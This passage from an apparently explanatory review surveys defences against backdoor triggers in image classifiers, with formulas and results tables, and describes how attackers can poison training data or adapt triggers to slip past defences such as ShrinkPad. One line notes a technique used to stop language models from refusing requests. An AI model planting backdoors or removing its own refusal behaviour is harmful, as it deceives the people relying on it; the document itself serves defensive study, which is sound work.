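Without the second head, the stem could discard information about the frog once it detected the white square, because the square alone determines the label. The second head needs that information to redraw the image, so the stem has to keep it. The stem presumably also keeps some information about the square, so the classification head can still learn to link the square to "automobile". After training, the defender discards both heads, freezes the stem and trains a new classification head on clean images only, so nothing in the new head's training links the square to "automobile".

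With 2,500 clean CIFAR-10 images (5% of the training set), this lowered the average attack success rate over ten attacks from 98.0% to 4.8%. Clean accuracy also fell substantially, from 88.5% to 82.9%. On GTSRB, clean accuracy fell by only about one point, and the attack success rate fell to 1.4%.

The method depends on how much of the network the defender replaces. The network in this test has 14 layers, and the trigger is a blended one:

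| Layers in the replaced head | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.4% | 88.0% |
| 3 | 10.6% | 83.8% |
| 5 | 3.0% | 75.0% |

A single layer is too small to hold the whole backdoor, so part of it stays in the stem, while five layers are too many to retrain on 2,500 images. The redrawing task matters just as much. When Wang, Hong and colleagues left it out, a nearly invisible trigger still succeeded on 99.99% of triggered inputs after they replaced the head, compared with 0.7% when they included the task.

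They do not report recovered accuracy, but one of their plots gives indirect evidence about it. The plot shows the stem's output, reduced to two dimensions, for automobile images carrying a trigger with the target class "airplane". These images lay among the clean airplanes after ordinary training, but among the clean automobiles after training with the redrawing task. In the second case, a new head would probably label them correctly. The plot covers only one attack.

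### A second head that learns the trigger first

A defender without clean images has to find the poisoned ones in the training set. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) showed a way to find them by how quickly their training loss falls. For all nine attacks in that study, the loss fell much faster on poisoned images than on clean ones, and for six of them the loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two passes through the data. This loss fell faster for stronger attacks.

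Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *End-to-End Anti-Backdoor Learning on Images and Time Series*, use this difference to train a second head to capture the backdoor. The head has two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, and is attached halfway along a ResNet-34. The trigger hardly affected predictions that early in Kaya and colleagues' VGG-16, but a head at that depth may still be able to learn the backdoor. Jiang and colleagues observed that some filters in the shallow layers respond to the trigger in nearly every poisoned image, and that deeper layers amplify the response. A head that trains on the poisoned labels from the start can use those filters directly.

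Training works as follows:

1. The second head trains alone on the whole dataset for two epochs (passes through the data).
2. Each image gets a score for how quickly its loss fell, Δℓ = Σ_{i=2}^{n} (L_i − L_{i−1}) / (i − 1)², where L_i is its loss in epoch i. Early drops count most.
3. The 20% of images with the steepest drops form the suspect set, and the other 80% form the presumed clean set.
4. Among the steepest 1%, the label that the second head predicts most often is taken as the target class. Each of these images gets a new label, the class that the main head scores highest apart from the target class.
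5. The main head trains on the presumed clean set and the relabelled images, while the second head trains on the suspect set with its original labels. The defender then updates the sets after every epoch.

Suppose the loss on a poisoned frog goes from 2.3 to 0.4 to 0.1 over three epochs. Its score is −1.9 − 0.3/4, or about −1.98. A clean frog whose loss goes from 2.3 to 1.9 to 1.6 scores about −0.48. The poisoned frog goes into the suspect set. If the main head has learned from clean frogs what frogs look like, it supplies the label "frog". After training, the defender removes the second head and uses only the main one.

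Across nine attacks on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate fell from 98.6% to 5.8%, and average clean accuracy rose slightly, from 85.6% to 86.1%. The highest remaining attack success rates were 12.2% for an input-dependent trigger and 25.6% for a composite attack, which combines features of existing classes. In both cases, the suspect set did not include all the poisoned images. It included 91.6% of them for the composite attack, compared with 100% for BadNets.

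Jiang and colleagues also checked the new labels at the tenth of 60 epochs and found them correct for 84% of the relabelled BadNets images, 76% of the blended ones and 89% of those with input-dependent triggers. For attacks that change the labels, these figures are the closest thing in the four papers to a recovered accuracy. However, they describe the most suspicious training images, not new test images, and the relabelling rule excludes the target class, which the main head can predict at test time. On the other hand, the main head still had most of its training left.

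For the two clean-label attacks, all the new labels were wrong, because the poisoned images belong to the target class, the one class that the rule never assigns. The wrong labels still weaken the link between the trigger and the target class, and both attacks had final success rates below 0.3%.

The position of the second head mainly affects clean accuracy. Moving it from the second of the network's four blocks to the third lowered clean accuracy by five points on average, and moving it to the fourth lowered it by nine. This is probably because the second head trains the layers below it to respond to the trigger, so placing it deeper damages more of the layers that the main head uses. Replacing the second head with a small separate network raised attack success by about one point and left clean accuracy unchanged.

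### Pushing two branches apart

*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Trapping and Removing, the most recent of the three defences. The method adds a shallow shortcut from the image to the final classifier, in parallel with the main branch, and deletes it after training. It doesn't sort the images. Like EarlyExodus, it trains its two predictions to diverge, and the paper gives the full loss. Zhu, Wang and colleagues are not the team that developed the neural polarizer.

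Let p_m and p_s be the class scores of the main branch and the shortcut, and a_m and a_s the activations that each passes to the classifier. The combined prediction is p = w_m p_m + w_s p_s, where the weights w_m and w_s add up to 1. Training reduces the sum of five terms:

- The classification loss, −log p_y, where y is the label in the dataset. For a poisoned frog, y is "automobile", and either branch can supply it.
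- The similarity of the activations, cos(a_m, a_s), which pushes the two branches to describe an image differently.
- The negative distance between the predictions, −α‖p_m − p_s‖₂, which rewards different class scores. The strength α is 1 for CIFAR-10.
- A term that keeps each branch away from what the other has learned, cos(a_m, c_s) + cos(a_s, c_m). Here c_m and c_s are the average activations of the two branches, in the previous epoch, for images with the same label.
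- A term that keeps the shortcut on its course, −cos(a_s, c_s).

In the first epoch, training uses only the classification loss, and the shortcut learns the trigger faster than the main branch. The other loss terms then preserve this difference. Because all five terms apply to every image, the defender does not need to identify the poisoned ones.

The weights depend on the entropy E of each prediction, with w_m = E(p_m) / (E(p_m) + E(p_s)). The less certain branch gets more weight so that the main branch learns the easy clean images that the shortcut has already learned. With equal weights, the ability to classify these images stayed in the shortcut and was lost when the shortcut was deleted, and clean accuracy for the BadNets attack was 82.2% instead of about 90%.

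On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the method lowered the average success rate of ten attacks from 94.5% to 0.4% and clean accuracy by about one percentage point. It needs no clean images, and in a test with a smaller network it lengthened training by only about a quarter. Without the distance between predictions, all five attacks that Zhu, Wang and colleagues used for this comparison still succeeded more than 75% of the time.

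### A different answer can still be wrong

None of the five terms uses the original class of a poisoned image, so the loss can reward a wrong answer as much as the right one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a truck image carries a trigger with target class "dog", and the shortcut gives "truck" 0.02, "dog" 0.97 and "ship" 0.01. If the main branch gives "truck" 0.90 and the other two classes 0.05 each, the distance between the two branches' predictions is 1.27. If it gives "ship" 0.90 and the others 0.05 each, the distance is 1.28.

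Zhu, Wang and colleagues show this happening in practice with the scores for one poisoned CIFAR-10 image from the BadNets attack. The shortcut gives the target class a score of 0.99999. The main branch is just as confident in class 8, which is neither the target class nor the original one. They explain that the main branch often predicts an arbitrary class for poisoned images, as long as it differs from the shortcut's. The main branch's extreme confidence also reduces its weight almost to zero, so the shortcut satisfies the classification loss by itself and nothing trains the main branch to give a better answer.

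The image comes from the training set, and the main branch may do better on new triggered inputs. But these contain the same trigger, so the branch could easily predict some other class for them too. Zhu, Wang and colleagues measure only attack success and clean accuracy, which would not reveal this. EarlyExodus may have the same problem if its objective rewards only disagreement. *Trap and Replace* and the relabelling by Jiang and colleagues are less prone to this problem, because each trains the main output on labels that are at least meant to be correct.

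### When the trigger is not the easy part

A shallow trap works only if it learns the trigger before the main output does, and some triggers are slow to learn. In *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*, Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024) tracked the loss on poisoned images for seven attacks on CIFAR-10. The network learned the poisoned images faster than clean ones for some attacks and more slowly for others. Slow learning is plausible for a faint trigger, because the network has to learn a frog labelled "automobile" much as it would learn an accidental labelling error.

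Such a trigger would defeat the sorting step of Jiang and colleagues. The poisoned images would end up in the presumed clean set, and the main head would learn the backdoor from them. The steepest 1% would consist of easy clean images, so the method would mistake their most common label for the target class and give wrong labels to images that had correct ones. Several target classes would also be a problem, because the method identifies only one. When Alex and colleagues put all seven attacks into one training set, each with its own target class, *Anti-Backdoor Learning* and the five other existing defences they tried all failed.

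Their own defence compares how each image's loss develops with that of 250 trustworthy images, discards the 40% of the training set that differs most in either direction, and trains again. This lowered the average attack success rate on CIFAR-10 to 8.0%, compared with an average of 64.5% for the other defences. About 8% of the images were poisoned, so most of the discarded images are clean.

Trapping and Removing has difficulty with WaNet and input-dependent triggers. Their training data include images that carry a trigger but keep their true labels, so the shortcut needs more epochs to learn the pattern. The size of the shortcut then becomes critical:

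| Convolutional blocks in the shortcut | Attack success rate, WaNet | Attack success rate, input-dependent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.7% | 86.3% |
| 2 | 1.3% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 80.4% | 65.2% |

A small shortcut fails to capture the trigger, while a large one captures it but becomes so confident that the weighting rule assigns the poisoned images to the main branch. Zhu, Wang and colleagues use one block for each time the main branch halves the image's resolution. That gives two blocks here and three for a ResNet-18, where both attacks' success rates also stayed below 2%. This sizing rule has worked so far, but a defender without triggered inputs could not tell if it failed.

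Deliberately making a trigger slow to learn seems harder. Zhu, Wang and colleagues simulated an attacker who optimizes the trigger on a substitute network so that predictions on poisoned images stay uncertain. The attack succeeded on 99.99% of triggered inputs without the defence and on none with it. A second attacker, who tried to keep the shortcut from learning the trigger, did no better. The optimized triggers lost these properties when the defender trained a new network from random weights. A third attacker made the activations of poisoned images resemble those of clean ones, but the attack's success rate was still only 1.9%.

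## Subtracting the trigger's direction inside the network

A defence that acts during training comes too late for a classifier already running in a car or a camera. Ahlers and colleagues designed FIRE (Feature-space Inference-time REpair) to correct such a network's activations as it processes each suspicious image, without changing its weights. The correction by Li, Xiang and colleagues also changed activations, but it required a reconstructed trigger and fitted separate parameters for every neuron. FIRE subtracts a single vector, which the defender can estimate from the suspicious images.

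### One shift for every image

Let h(x) be the activations of some hidden layer for image x, and let g stand for the remaining layers, so the network's output is g(h(x)). If x' is the same image with the trigger added, the trigger has shifted the activations by

b(x) = h(x') − h(x)

Ahlers and colleagues hypothesize that at some layer this shift is roughly the same for every image, though it could differ completely between images. If so, the average shift, or trigger direction, is a good approximation of the shift in any one image. Subtracting it from a triggered input's activations should leave roughly the activations the image would have produced without the trigger.

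A defender who has N images both with and without the trigger can compute the average directly:

b̂ = (1/N) Σ_i (h(x_i') − h(x_i))

The repaired activations are h(x') − αb̂, and the remaining layers turn them into a label. The factor α sets the strength of the repair and is normally 1.

In an invented example, a layer has only two activations, and the remaining layers return "truck" if the first is larger and "dog" if the second is. A clean truck image produces (3, 1). Adding the trigger changes the activations to (3, 5), so the network returns "dog". The defender has three other images, each with and without the trigger, and the trigger shifts their activations by (0, 4), (0.5, 3.5) and (0.1, 3.9), an average of (0.2, 3.8). Subtracting this average from (3, 5) gives (2.8, 1.2), and the network returns "truck" again. The average differs slightly from the truck image's actual shift of (0,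 4), but the prediction is correct as long as the first activation ends up larger than the second.

The average shift was in use before FIRE. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, credit it to Zheng and colleagues (2022), who used it to measure how much each neuron contributes to a backdoor. *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense via Activation Space Manipulation* (2025) describes the trigger with directions specific to each class, and *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) applies the average shift to a different type of network.

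In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) tested whether the trigger direction alone has the same effect as the trigger. In a ResNet-18 with a BadNets backdoor, they moved the activations of 100 clean CIFAR-10 images along that direction in small steps. The target class's average score rose from about 7% to about 90% after 60% of the usual shift, and to nearly 100% after the full shift. Adding the vector therefore works like adding the trigger. Recovering the correct prediction also requires that enough evidence of the original class remain after the vector is subtracted.

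### A test with 100 known pairs

Ahlers and colleagues first tested this under ideal conditions. They trained PreActResNet-18, a variant of ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, and the deeper PreActResNet-34 on CIFAR-10. They used seven attacks on each, for a total of 21 configurations, and poisoned 10% of the training data in every one. They added the real trigger to 100 clean images and computed the average shift at five depths, after the first convolutional layer and each of the four blocks that follow.

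Three of the attacks are new here. Blind plants its backdoor through tampered training code, Bpp reduces the number of colour levels in the image, and FTROJAN hides its trigger in the image's frequencies. The table gives recovered accuracy in percent for the PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, without a repair and with a repair at each depth:

| Attack | Clean accuracy | No repair | First layer | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
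|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91.84 | 5.27 | 91.12 | 91.66 | 91.63 | 91.33 | 78.64 |
| Blended | 93.57 | 0.18 | 92.97 | 90.18 | 78.83 | 67.64 | 50.55 |
| Blind | 80.17 | 0.40 | 74.30 | 76.02 | 76.48 | 69.02 | 4.27 |
| Bpp | 90.99 | 0.39 | 0.72 | 82.71 | 85.70 | 84.34 | 66.62 |
| FTROJAN | 93.56 | 0.00 | 93.52 | 92.63 | 75.64 | 55.13 | 38.91 |
| Input-dependent (IAD) | 91.28 | 2.54 | 2.66 | 4.24 | 8.84 | 22.36 | 88.13 |
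| WaNet | 91.19 | 3.90 | 13.33 | 7.30 | 89.69 | 87.42 | 59.96 |

For BadNets, subtracting one vector raised recovered accuracy from 5.27% to 91.66%, close to the network's clean accuracy of 91.84%. At the best depth, recovered accuracy was within one point of clean accuracy, or above it, in 10 of the 21 configurations. The largest gap was 13.41 points, for the input-dependent attack on GTSRB, where recovered accuracy was 84.10% and clean accuracy was 97.51%.

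The best depth for repair depended mostly on the attack, probably because triggers take effect at different depths. It was similar across the datasets and networks. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis* (2023) found that the difference between clean and triggered activations tends to peak at one critical layer, which Ahlers and colleagues place in the second half of the network. Repair often worked best before that layer, so the best place to remove a trigger is not always where it is easiest to detect.

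These are the best of five results on the test images, so they show what a defender could achieve by choosing the right depth. A defender with 100 real pairs could probably choose well by holding some back for testing.

The high values after the first layer also need some care. That layer is a convolution, which is a linear operation, so subtracting the average shift just after it is equivalent to subtracting the average change from the pixels. With W for the convolution:

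Wx' − avg(Wx_i' − Wx_i) = W(x' − avg(x_i' − x_i))

For a patch trigger, this replaces the patch with the average colours of clean images at that spot. Anyone who knew the trigger could do the same in an image editor. The good results for BadNets, Blended and FTROJAN at this depth are therefore weak evidence for the hypothesis about hidden layers.

WaNet and the input-dependent attack provide better evidence because they change pixels differently in each image. The average pixel change is therefore of little use, and subtracting the average change after the first layer restored only 13% of the labels for WaNet and 3% for the input-dependent attack. The same operation restored 90% for WaNet after the second block and 88% for the input-dependent attack after the fourth. By then the network had evidently turned many different pixel changes into similar shifts.

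### Estimating the direction without the trigger

Most defenders don't have the trigger. Ahlers and colleagues point out that a reconstructed trigger could supply the pairs, but they did not test how well that works. They propose instead to use two unrelated sets of images, clean reference images and images that a detector has flagged as triggered. The first estimate is the difference between the average activations of the two sets:

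b̂_diff = avg h(flagged) − avg h(clean)

If both sets contain a similar mix of classes, the differences between individual images mostly cancel out and the trigger's shift remains. If an attacker put stickers only on stop signs, the estimate would also include the difference between a stop sign and an average traffic sign, and subtracting the estimate would remove some of the evidence for "stop sign". Ahlers and colleagues report no test with flagged images from a single class.

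The second estimate compares each flagged image with an altered copy of itself. It relies on a finding by Gao and colleagues (2024) that damaging an image slightly tends to disrupt the features of a trigger more than those of the object. Let A be the alteration, here a blur and a random change of colours. Then

b̂_aug = avg(h(x') − h(A(x')))

If the blur removes the trigger's effect but leaves the truck recognisable, the difference is mostly the trigger's shift. This estimate depends on how fragile the trigger is, but not on the mix of classes.

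FIRE combines the two estimates:

b̂ = λb̂_diff + (1 − λ)b̂_aug

Ahlers and colleagues set λ to 0.5. If the difference of averages in the truck example were (−0.4, 4.4) and the altered copies gave (0.8, 3.2), the combined estimate would be (0.2, 3.8), the same estimate that the three pairs gave.

### Repairing images as they arrive

In the realistic version, a separate detector checks every image and passes the suspicious ones to FIRE. The defender also has 100 clean images. The defence works as follows:

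1. Before deployment, compute the average activations of the clean images at each of the five depths.
2. When a flagged image arrives, run it through the network and record the label.
3. At the first depth, add the image and its altered copy to the running averages and compute a new b̂.
4. Subtract b̂ from the image's activations and run the remaining layers.
5. If the label differs from the recorded one, return the new label and stop. Otherwise, repeat steps 3 and 4 at the next depth. If no depth changes the label, return the recorded one.

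Like Orion's vote, this rule doesn't depend on knowing the target class. Unlike the vote, it can still return the recorded label.

For BadNets on CIFAR-10 with the PreActResNet-18, recovered accuracy was 22.56% on the first flagged image and 86.22% on the tenth. Recovered accuracy on the tenth flagged image ranged from 42% to 89% across all 21 configurations.

These results are well below those with known pairs, especially for WaNet on GTSRB, where subtracting at the best depth had restored 96% of the labels but the streaming version restored only 42% on the tenth image. A likely cause is the stopping rule, which returns the first changed label whether or not that depth suits the attack. Even with known pairs, subtracting after the first layer restored only 27% of the WaNet labels on GTSRB, so a label that changes at that depth often changes to another wrong one. Stopping early also leaves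 less data for the deeper layers, because their running averages include only the images that reach them. By the tenth image, the depth that works best may have processed only a few.

### Why the first image is hard

The formula for b̂ explains the poor start. When the first flagged image arrives, the average over flagged images consists of that image alone, so its activations cancel out in the subtraction. With λ = 0.5 and α = 1, the repaired activations are

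½ avg h(clean) + ½ h(A(x'))

Half of this is the average of the clean images, which is the same for every new image. The other half comes from the blurred copy, which may still contain part of the trigger.

The problem shrinks quickly as more images are flagged. At a depth that has processed every flagged image so far, the repaired activations of the t-th image keep 1 − 1/t of the difference between that image and the average of the earlier ones. That is half the difference for the second image and nine tenths for the tenth.

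Ahlers and colleagues also tried each estimate alone. With only the difference of averages (λ = 1), the first image's activations move exactly to the clean average. In the Blind test on CIFAR-10, the network happened to assign that average to the target class, so recovered accuracy on the first image was zero. With only the altered copies (λ = 0), the first repair amounts to classifying the altered image. This version requires no clean images, but the combination generally did better. With the combination, recovered accuracy on the tenth flagged image stopped improving for most attacks once the clean set had about ten images.

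A defender might avoid the slow start with a direction computed before any triggered image arrives. Iwahana and colleagues compute one from clean images alone. For each class k, they find the shortest vector s_k that moves every clean image into that class when added to the activations just before the last layer:

minimize ½‖s_k‖² subject to (w_k − w_j)·(a_i + s_k) ≥ 0 for every image i and every class j ≠ k

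Here a_i is the list of activations for clean image i, and w_k holds the last layer's weights for class k. The condition requires class k to score at least as high as every other class. An unusually short vector suggests that its class is the target, as an unusually small mask does in Neural Cleanse. With BadNets on CIFAR-10, the target class's vector was 2.35 standard deviations shorter than the average over the ten classes, while the next shortest was only 0.44 standard deviations below the average. The vectors also closely resembled the real average shifts.

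Iwahana and colleagues fine-tune the network with this vector, rather than subtracting it at run time, so that shifted activations still lead to the correct label. Across six attacks on CIFAR-10, this lowered the average attack success rate from 99.7% to 2.4% and clean accuracy from 93.7% to 92.2%. They do not report recovered accuracy.

FIRE could perhaps start with such a vector, but only at the end of the network. In the CIFAR-10 test with known pairs, subtracting after the fourth block restored the correct label 13 to 72 percentage points less often than subtracting at the best depth for six of the seven attacks. For the seventh, which is input-dependent, subtracting after the fourth block worked best.

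### Cleaning the image instead

Two older methods remove the trigger from the image before classification. ZIP, from Shi, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Black-box Backdoor Defense via Zero-shot Image Purification*, first blurs the image to destroy the trigger. It then restores the lost detail with a diffusion model, a generative network that turns random noise into an image in many small steps. At each step, ZIP keeps the generated picture consistent with the blurred one:

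x̂ = A⁺Ax' + (I − A⁺A)x_gen

Here A averages blocks of pixels, A⁺ stretches the result back to full size, and x_gen is the picture the diffusion model has produced so far. The first term supplies the suspicious image's coarse content and the second adds fine detail. This formula is for a noise-free picture, but ZIP also accounts for the noise that remains at each step. The defender only needs to be able to submit images to the classifier, so ZIP also works with a commercial service that reveals nothing about its network. However, some of the restored detail is invented. Yu, Meerza and colleagues (2026) warn in *SemPurify* that diffusion models can still change an image's content, and guide the restoration with a description of what the image shows.

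ShrinkPad, a much simpler method, shrinks the image by a few pixels and places it at a random position on a black background of the original size. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021) proposed it in *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* after finding that moving a 3 by 3 patch by two or three pixels reduced the attack success rate from 100% to below 50%. Shrinking CIFAR-10 images by four pixels lowered the attack success rate to 1.6% on a VGG-19, but clean accuracy fell from 91.9% to 87.6%. According to *Mask and Restore* (2023), altering images more strongly with either blurring or ShrinkPad disables more triggers but also lowers clean accuracy.

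Ahlers and colleagues ran both methods on their 21 networks. The table gives recovered accuracy in percent for the PreActResNet-18:

| Dataset and attack | ZIP | ShrinkPad | FIRE, first image | FIRE, tenth image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 27.2 | 67.4 | 22.6 | 86.2 |
| CIFAR-10, Blended | 45.0 | 33.8 | 25.4 | 64.0 |
| CIFAR-10, Blind | 0.6 | 26.9 | 3.8 | 69.8 |
| CIFAR-10, Bpp | 63.2 | 75.9 | 29.4 | 78.2 |
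| CIFAR-10, FTROJAN | 61.0 | 78.9 | 29.4 | 67.7 |
| CIFAR-10, IAD | 40.2 | 62.4 | 24.6 | 72.1 |
| CIFAR-10, WaNet | 33.6 | 65.6 | 17.6 | 71.4 |
| GTSRB, BadNets | 6.3 | 27.1 | 76.5 | 87.0 |
| GTSRB, Blended | 31.3 | 4.1 | 34.6 | 61.9 |
| GTSRB, Blind | 27.7 | 33.7 | 21.9 | 49.0 |
| GTSRB, Bpp | 69.9 | 28.2 | 85.3 | 82.7 |
| GTSRB, FTROJAN | 67.6 | 91.7 | 79.2 | 76.4 |
| GTSRB, IAD | 50.4 | 58.5 | 71.2 | 61.9 |
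| GTSRB, WaNet | 31.3 | 41.7 | 20.3 | 42.3 |

FIRE beat ZIP in 9 of the 21 configurations on the first flagged image and in all 21 on the tenth. It was also about a hundred times faster on the smaller network. On one A100 graphics card, ZIP took about 1.4 seconds or slightly more per image, while FIRE took between 11 and 27 milliseconds, plus at most a quarter of a second to compute the initial averages. Shi and colleagues report that ZIP runs 33 times faster when it processes many small images together as tiles of a large one, which would bring it to roughly 40 milliseconds per image. However, a car has to classify each traffic sign as it appears, so it can't use this batching.

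The comparison of accuracy is less reliable. Shi and colleagues reported that ZIP restored 79.10% of the labels for BadNets on CIFAR-10 and 96.03% on GTSRB, while Ahlers and colleagues measured 27.19% and 6.25%. Shi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 figure evidently includes images of the target class, because the undefended network classified exactly 10.00% of the images correctly, which is that class's share of the test set. Even if ZIP classified all the target-class images correctly, it must have restored about 77% of the other labels.

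The two teams used different networks and different software to create the attacks. All seven ZIP results on GTSRB are multiples of 1/256, which suggests that Ahlers and colleagues tested ZIP on only 256 of the dataset's images. A sample that small could shift a result by a few percentage points, but not by 90. ZIP may have run with unsuitable settings, or the triggers may have differed in how well they survive a blur. Until the cause is known, the evidence that ZIP is slow is stronger than the evidence that it is inaccurate.

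### When ShrinkPad does better

ShrinkPad outperformed FIRE in 17 of the 21 configurations on the first flagged image, often by a wide margin. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, it restored 67% of the labels, compared with 23% for FIRE. By the tenth image, ShrinkPad was ahead in only two configurations, both with FTROJAN triggers. ShrinkPad was the fastest method, at 3 to 5 milliseconds per image.

How much FIRE's later advantage matters depends on how often attacks occur. For a car that encounters a single stop sign with a sticker, ShrinkPad would be the better choice with most of these networks. The camera will probably give FIRE several images of the sign as the car approaches, but because they would all show the same sign, the difference of averages would include features of the sign as well as the trigger.

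A defender could also combine the methods. Ahlers and colleagues used ShrinkPad as the alteration A and estimated the direction from altered copies alone. As the formula predicts, recovered accuracy on the first image was the same as with ShrinkPad alone. Accuracy then improved with more images for six of the seven attacks on CIFAR-10.

But an attacker who expects ShrinkPad can defeat it. Li, Zhai and colleagues randomly flipped, shrank and padded the poisoned images during training, so the network learned the trigger in many positions and sizes. The patch attack then succeeded on 100% of triggered inputs despite ShrinkPad. Such training could also weaken FIRE's second estimate. If the trigger still works in the altered copy, subtracting the copy's activations removes much of the shift the defender wants to measure. Ahlers and colleagues suggest using only the difference of averages in that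 case, which brings back the problem with the first image.

### Traffic signs that get worse

In three GTSRB configurations, FIRE restored fewer labels on the tenth flagged image than on the first, even though more images should improve the estimate. Recovered accuracy fell from 85.3% to 82.7% for Bpp, from 79.2% to 76.4% for FTROJAN, and from 71.2% to 61.9% for the input-dependent attack. The GTSRB percentages are consistent with a test of 1,257 streams of ten images each. With that many streams, chance might explain the drops of two or three points, but it is unlikely to explain the nine-point drop.

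Ahlers and colleagues do not explain these drops. Most of the recovery may have come from the image's own altered copy. Because FIRE averages over all the copies, that copy makes up half of the repaired activations for the first image but only a twentieth for the tenth. If blurring alone removes a trigger's effect, replacing an image's own copy with an average would lose useful information. But this does not explain why the same three attacks improved on CIFAR-10.

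The Blind attack on GTSRB is a special case, because that network never trained properly. Its clean accuracy was only 57%, and it classified 41% of triggered inputs correctly without any defence. ZIP, ShrinkPad and FIRE's repair of the first image all lowered that share.

### Clean images that the detector flags by mistake

All the streaming results so far come from streams in which every flagged image carried the trigger. Ahlers and colleagues also tested streams in which 10% or 20% of the flagged images were clean, using the PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Average recovered accuracy on the tenth image fell from 72.8% to 71.6% with 10% clean images and to 68.5% with 20%. Accuracy fell most for WaNet, by 12.4 points with 20% clean images, but rose by 5.7 points for Blended and 4.3 for FTROJAN.

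The average loss should be modest. If a fifth of the flagged images have no trigger, the difference of averages contains only about four fifths of the trigger's shift. In the truck example, subtracting four fifths of the shift (0, 4) from (3, 5) leaves (3, 1.8), which the network still classifies as "truck".

Real streams could be far worse than these. Suppose a detector catches every triggered image and flags 5% of clean ones, the target rate for Orion's threshold. Clean images then make up 20% of the flagged ones only if about one image in six carries a trigger. If one image in a thousand does, about 98% of the flagged images are clean, and the estimated direction will be mostly unrelated to the trigger. Anyone who can get misleading images flagged could also distort the direction deliberately.

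Recovered accuracy also doesn't measure how often FIRE changes the labels of clean images flagged by mistake, because it counts only triggered inputs. Suppose a clean picture of a dog produces (1, 4) and the detector flags it. Subtracting (0.2, 3.8) gives (0.8, 0.2), so the network now returns "truck". A clean picture of a truck at (3, 1) would move to (2.8, −2.8) and keep its label. Images of the target class are probably most at risk, since the subtraction removes evidence for that class. Other images could also be affected, because FIRE tries up to five depths and returns the first label that differs.

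Ahlers and colleagues do not report how many falsely flagged images were classified correctly before the repair but not after it. Overall clean accuracy can fall by no more than the share of clean images that the detector flags, so a 5% false-positive rate would lower it by at most five percentage points. But when triggers are rare, even a small drop in clean accuracy can add more errors than the repair prevents.

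A gentler repair might reduce this harm. Ahlers and colleagues tested a projection, which measures how far an image lies from the clean average along the trigger direction and removes only that part:

h − [((h − μ)·b̂) / ‖b̂‖²] b̂

Here h is the image's activations and μ is the average activations of the clean images. If μ is (2, 2), the clean dog at (1, 4) moves to about (0.9, 2.1) and is still classified as a dog, while the triggered truck at (3, 5) moves to about (2.8, 2.0) and is classified as a truck again. In tests, which covered only triggered images, the projection improved recovery for BadNets, Blended and FTROJAN but could reduce it for WaNet and the input-dependent attack.

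A later method, *RePAIR* (2026), is for semantic segmentation, in which a network labels each pixel of an image. It corrects activations only at the pixels it has identified as affected, and makes no repairs if its clean reference images fail a screening.

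## Trigger directions in vision transformers

Ahlers and colleagues tested FIRE only on convolutional networks. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues point out in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* that defences built for those networks do much worse on vision transformers, which process images differently. They therefore examined whether a trigger causes a consistent shift in a transformer's activations too. Across 33 backdoored networks, adding the average shift to clean images' activations put 93.7% of the images in the target class. Subtracting it from triggered images' activations restored the original class for only 53.8% of them, whereas the networks classified 82.8% of clean images correctly.

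### Tokens and the residual stream

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. The network in this study, ViT-B/16, uses patches of 16 by 16 pixels and 768 numbers per token. The usual input size of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patch tokens. The network also adds a classification token, which does not correspond to any patch and collects information from the whole image. The network computes the class scores from this token's final value.

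The tokens pass through 12 blocks. Each block has an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and a small network that processes each token separately. Both steps add their output to the token instead of replacing it, and the running total is called the residual stream. If an early block detects a trigger and adds a particular vector to the stream, later blocks can use that vector, so it makes sense to look for a trigger direction.

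### Adding, subtracting and removing the direction

Karayalçin and colleagues computed the trigger direction at each layer from known pairs, with the same formula as Ahlers and colleagues. They made one version for the classification token alone (768 numbers) and one for all 197 tokens together (151,296 numbers). They then intervened in three ways:

- They added the direction to the activations of clean images and counted how many the network assigned to the target class.
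- They subtracted it from the activations of triggered images and measured recovered accuracy.
- They removed it from the weights, so that the network could no longer write anything along that direction.

The first two are forms of activation steering, which changes the activations while the network runs. The third changes each weight matrix W permanently:

W_new = W − r rᵀ W

Here r is the trigger direction, scaled to length 1. For any input v, the matrix outputs Wv, and rᵀWv measures how far that output extends along r. Multiplying rᵀWv by r gives the part of the output along r, which the formula subtracts. The team applied the formula to the first layer, which creates the tokens, and to every matrix through which a block adds to the residual stream. The direction needs 768 entries to fit these matrices, so it is presumably the one for the classification token. The method comes from Arditi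 and colleagues (2024), who used it to stop language models from refusing requests.

In the two-activation example used for FIRE, a clean truck produced (3, 1) and a triggered truck (3, 5), and the network returned "dog" if the second activation was larger. The trigger direction r is (0, 1). Removing it from the weights turns both trucks into (3, 0), so the network returns "truck" for both. But a clean dog at (1, 4) becomes (1, 0), so the network returns "truck" for it too. With 768 dimensions, most of the evidence for "dog" should lie in other directions, but some may lie along r.

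### Results on 33 networks

The study took its backdoored networks from the public collection that Wu and colleagues maintain for BackdoorBench. It covered six attacks on CIFAR-10, seven on CIFAR-100 and three on Tiny ImageNet, each with 1%, 5% and 10% of the training data poisoned, for a total of 48 networks. The averages exclude the 15 networks on which the attack succeeded less than 90% of the time. The attacks included SSBA, which hides a different, nearly invisible pattern in each image, and TrojanNN, which uses a visible patch that the attacker computes to excite chosen neurons.

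All figures are percentages:

| Intervention and measure | CIFAR-10 (12 networks) | CIFAR-100 (13) | Tiny ImageNet (8) | All 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: clean accuracy | 95.4 | 78.6 | 70.7 | 82.8 |
| None: attack success rate | 97.6 | 96.9 | 99.0 | 97.7 |
| None: recovered accuracy | 2.3 | 2.6 | 0.8 | 2.1 |
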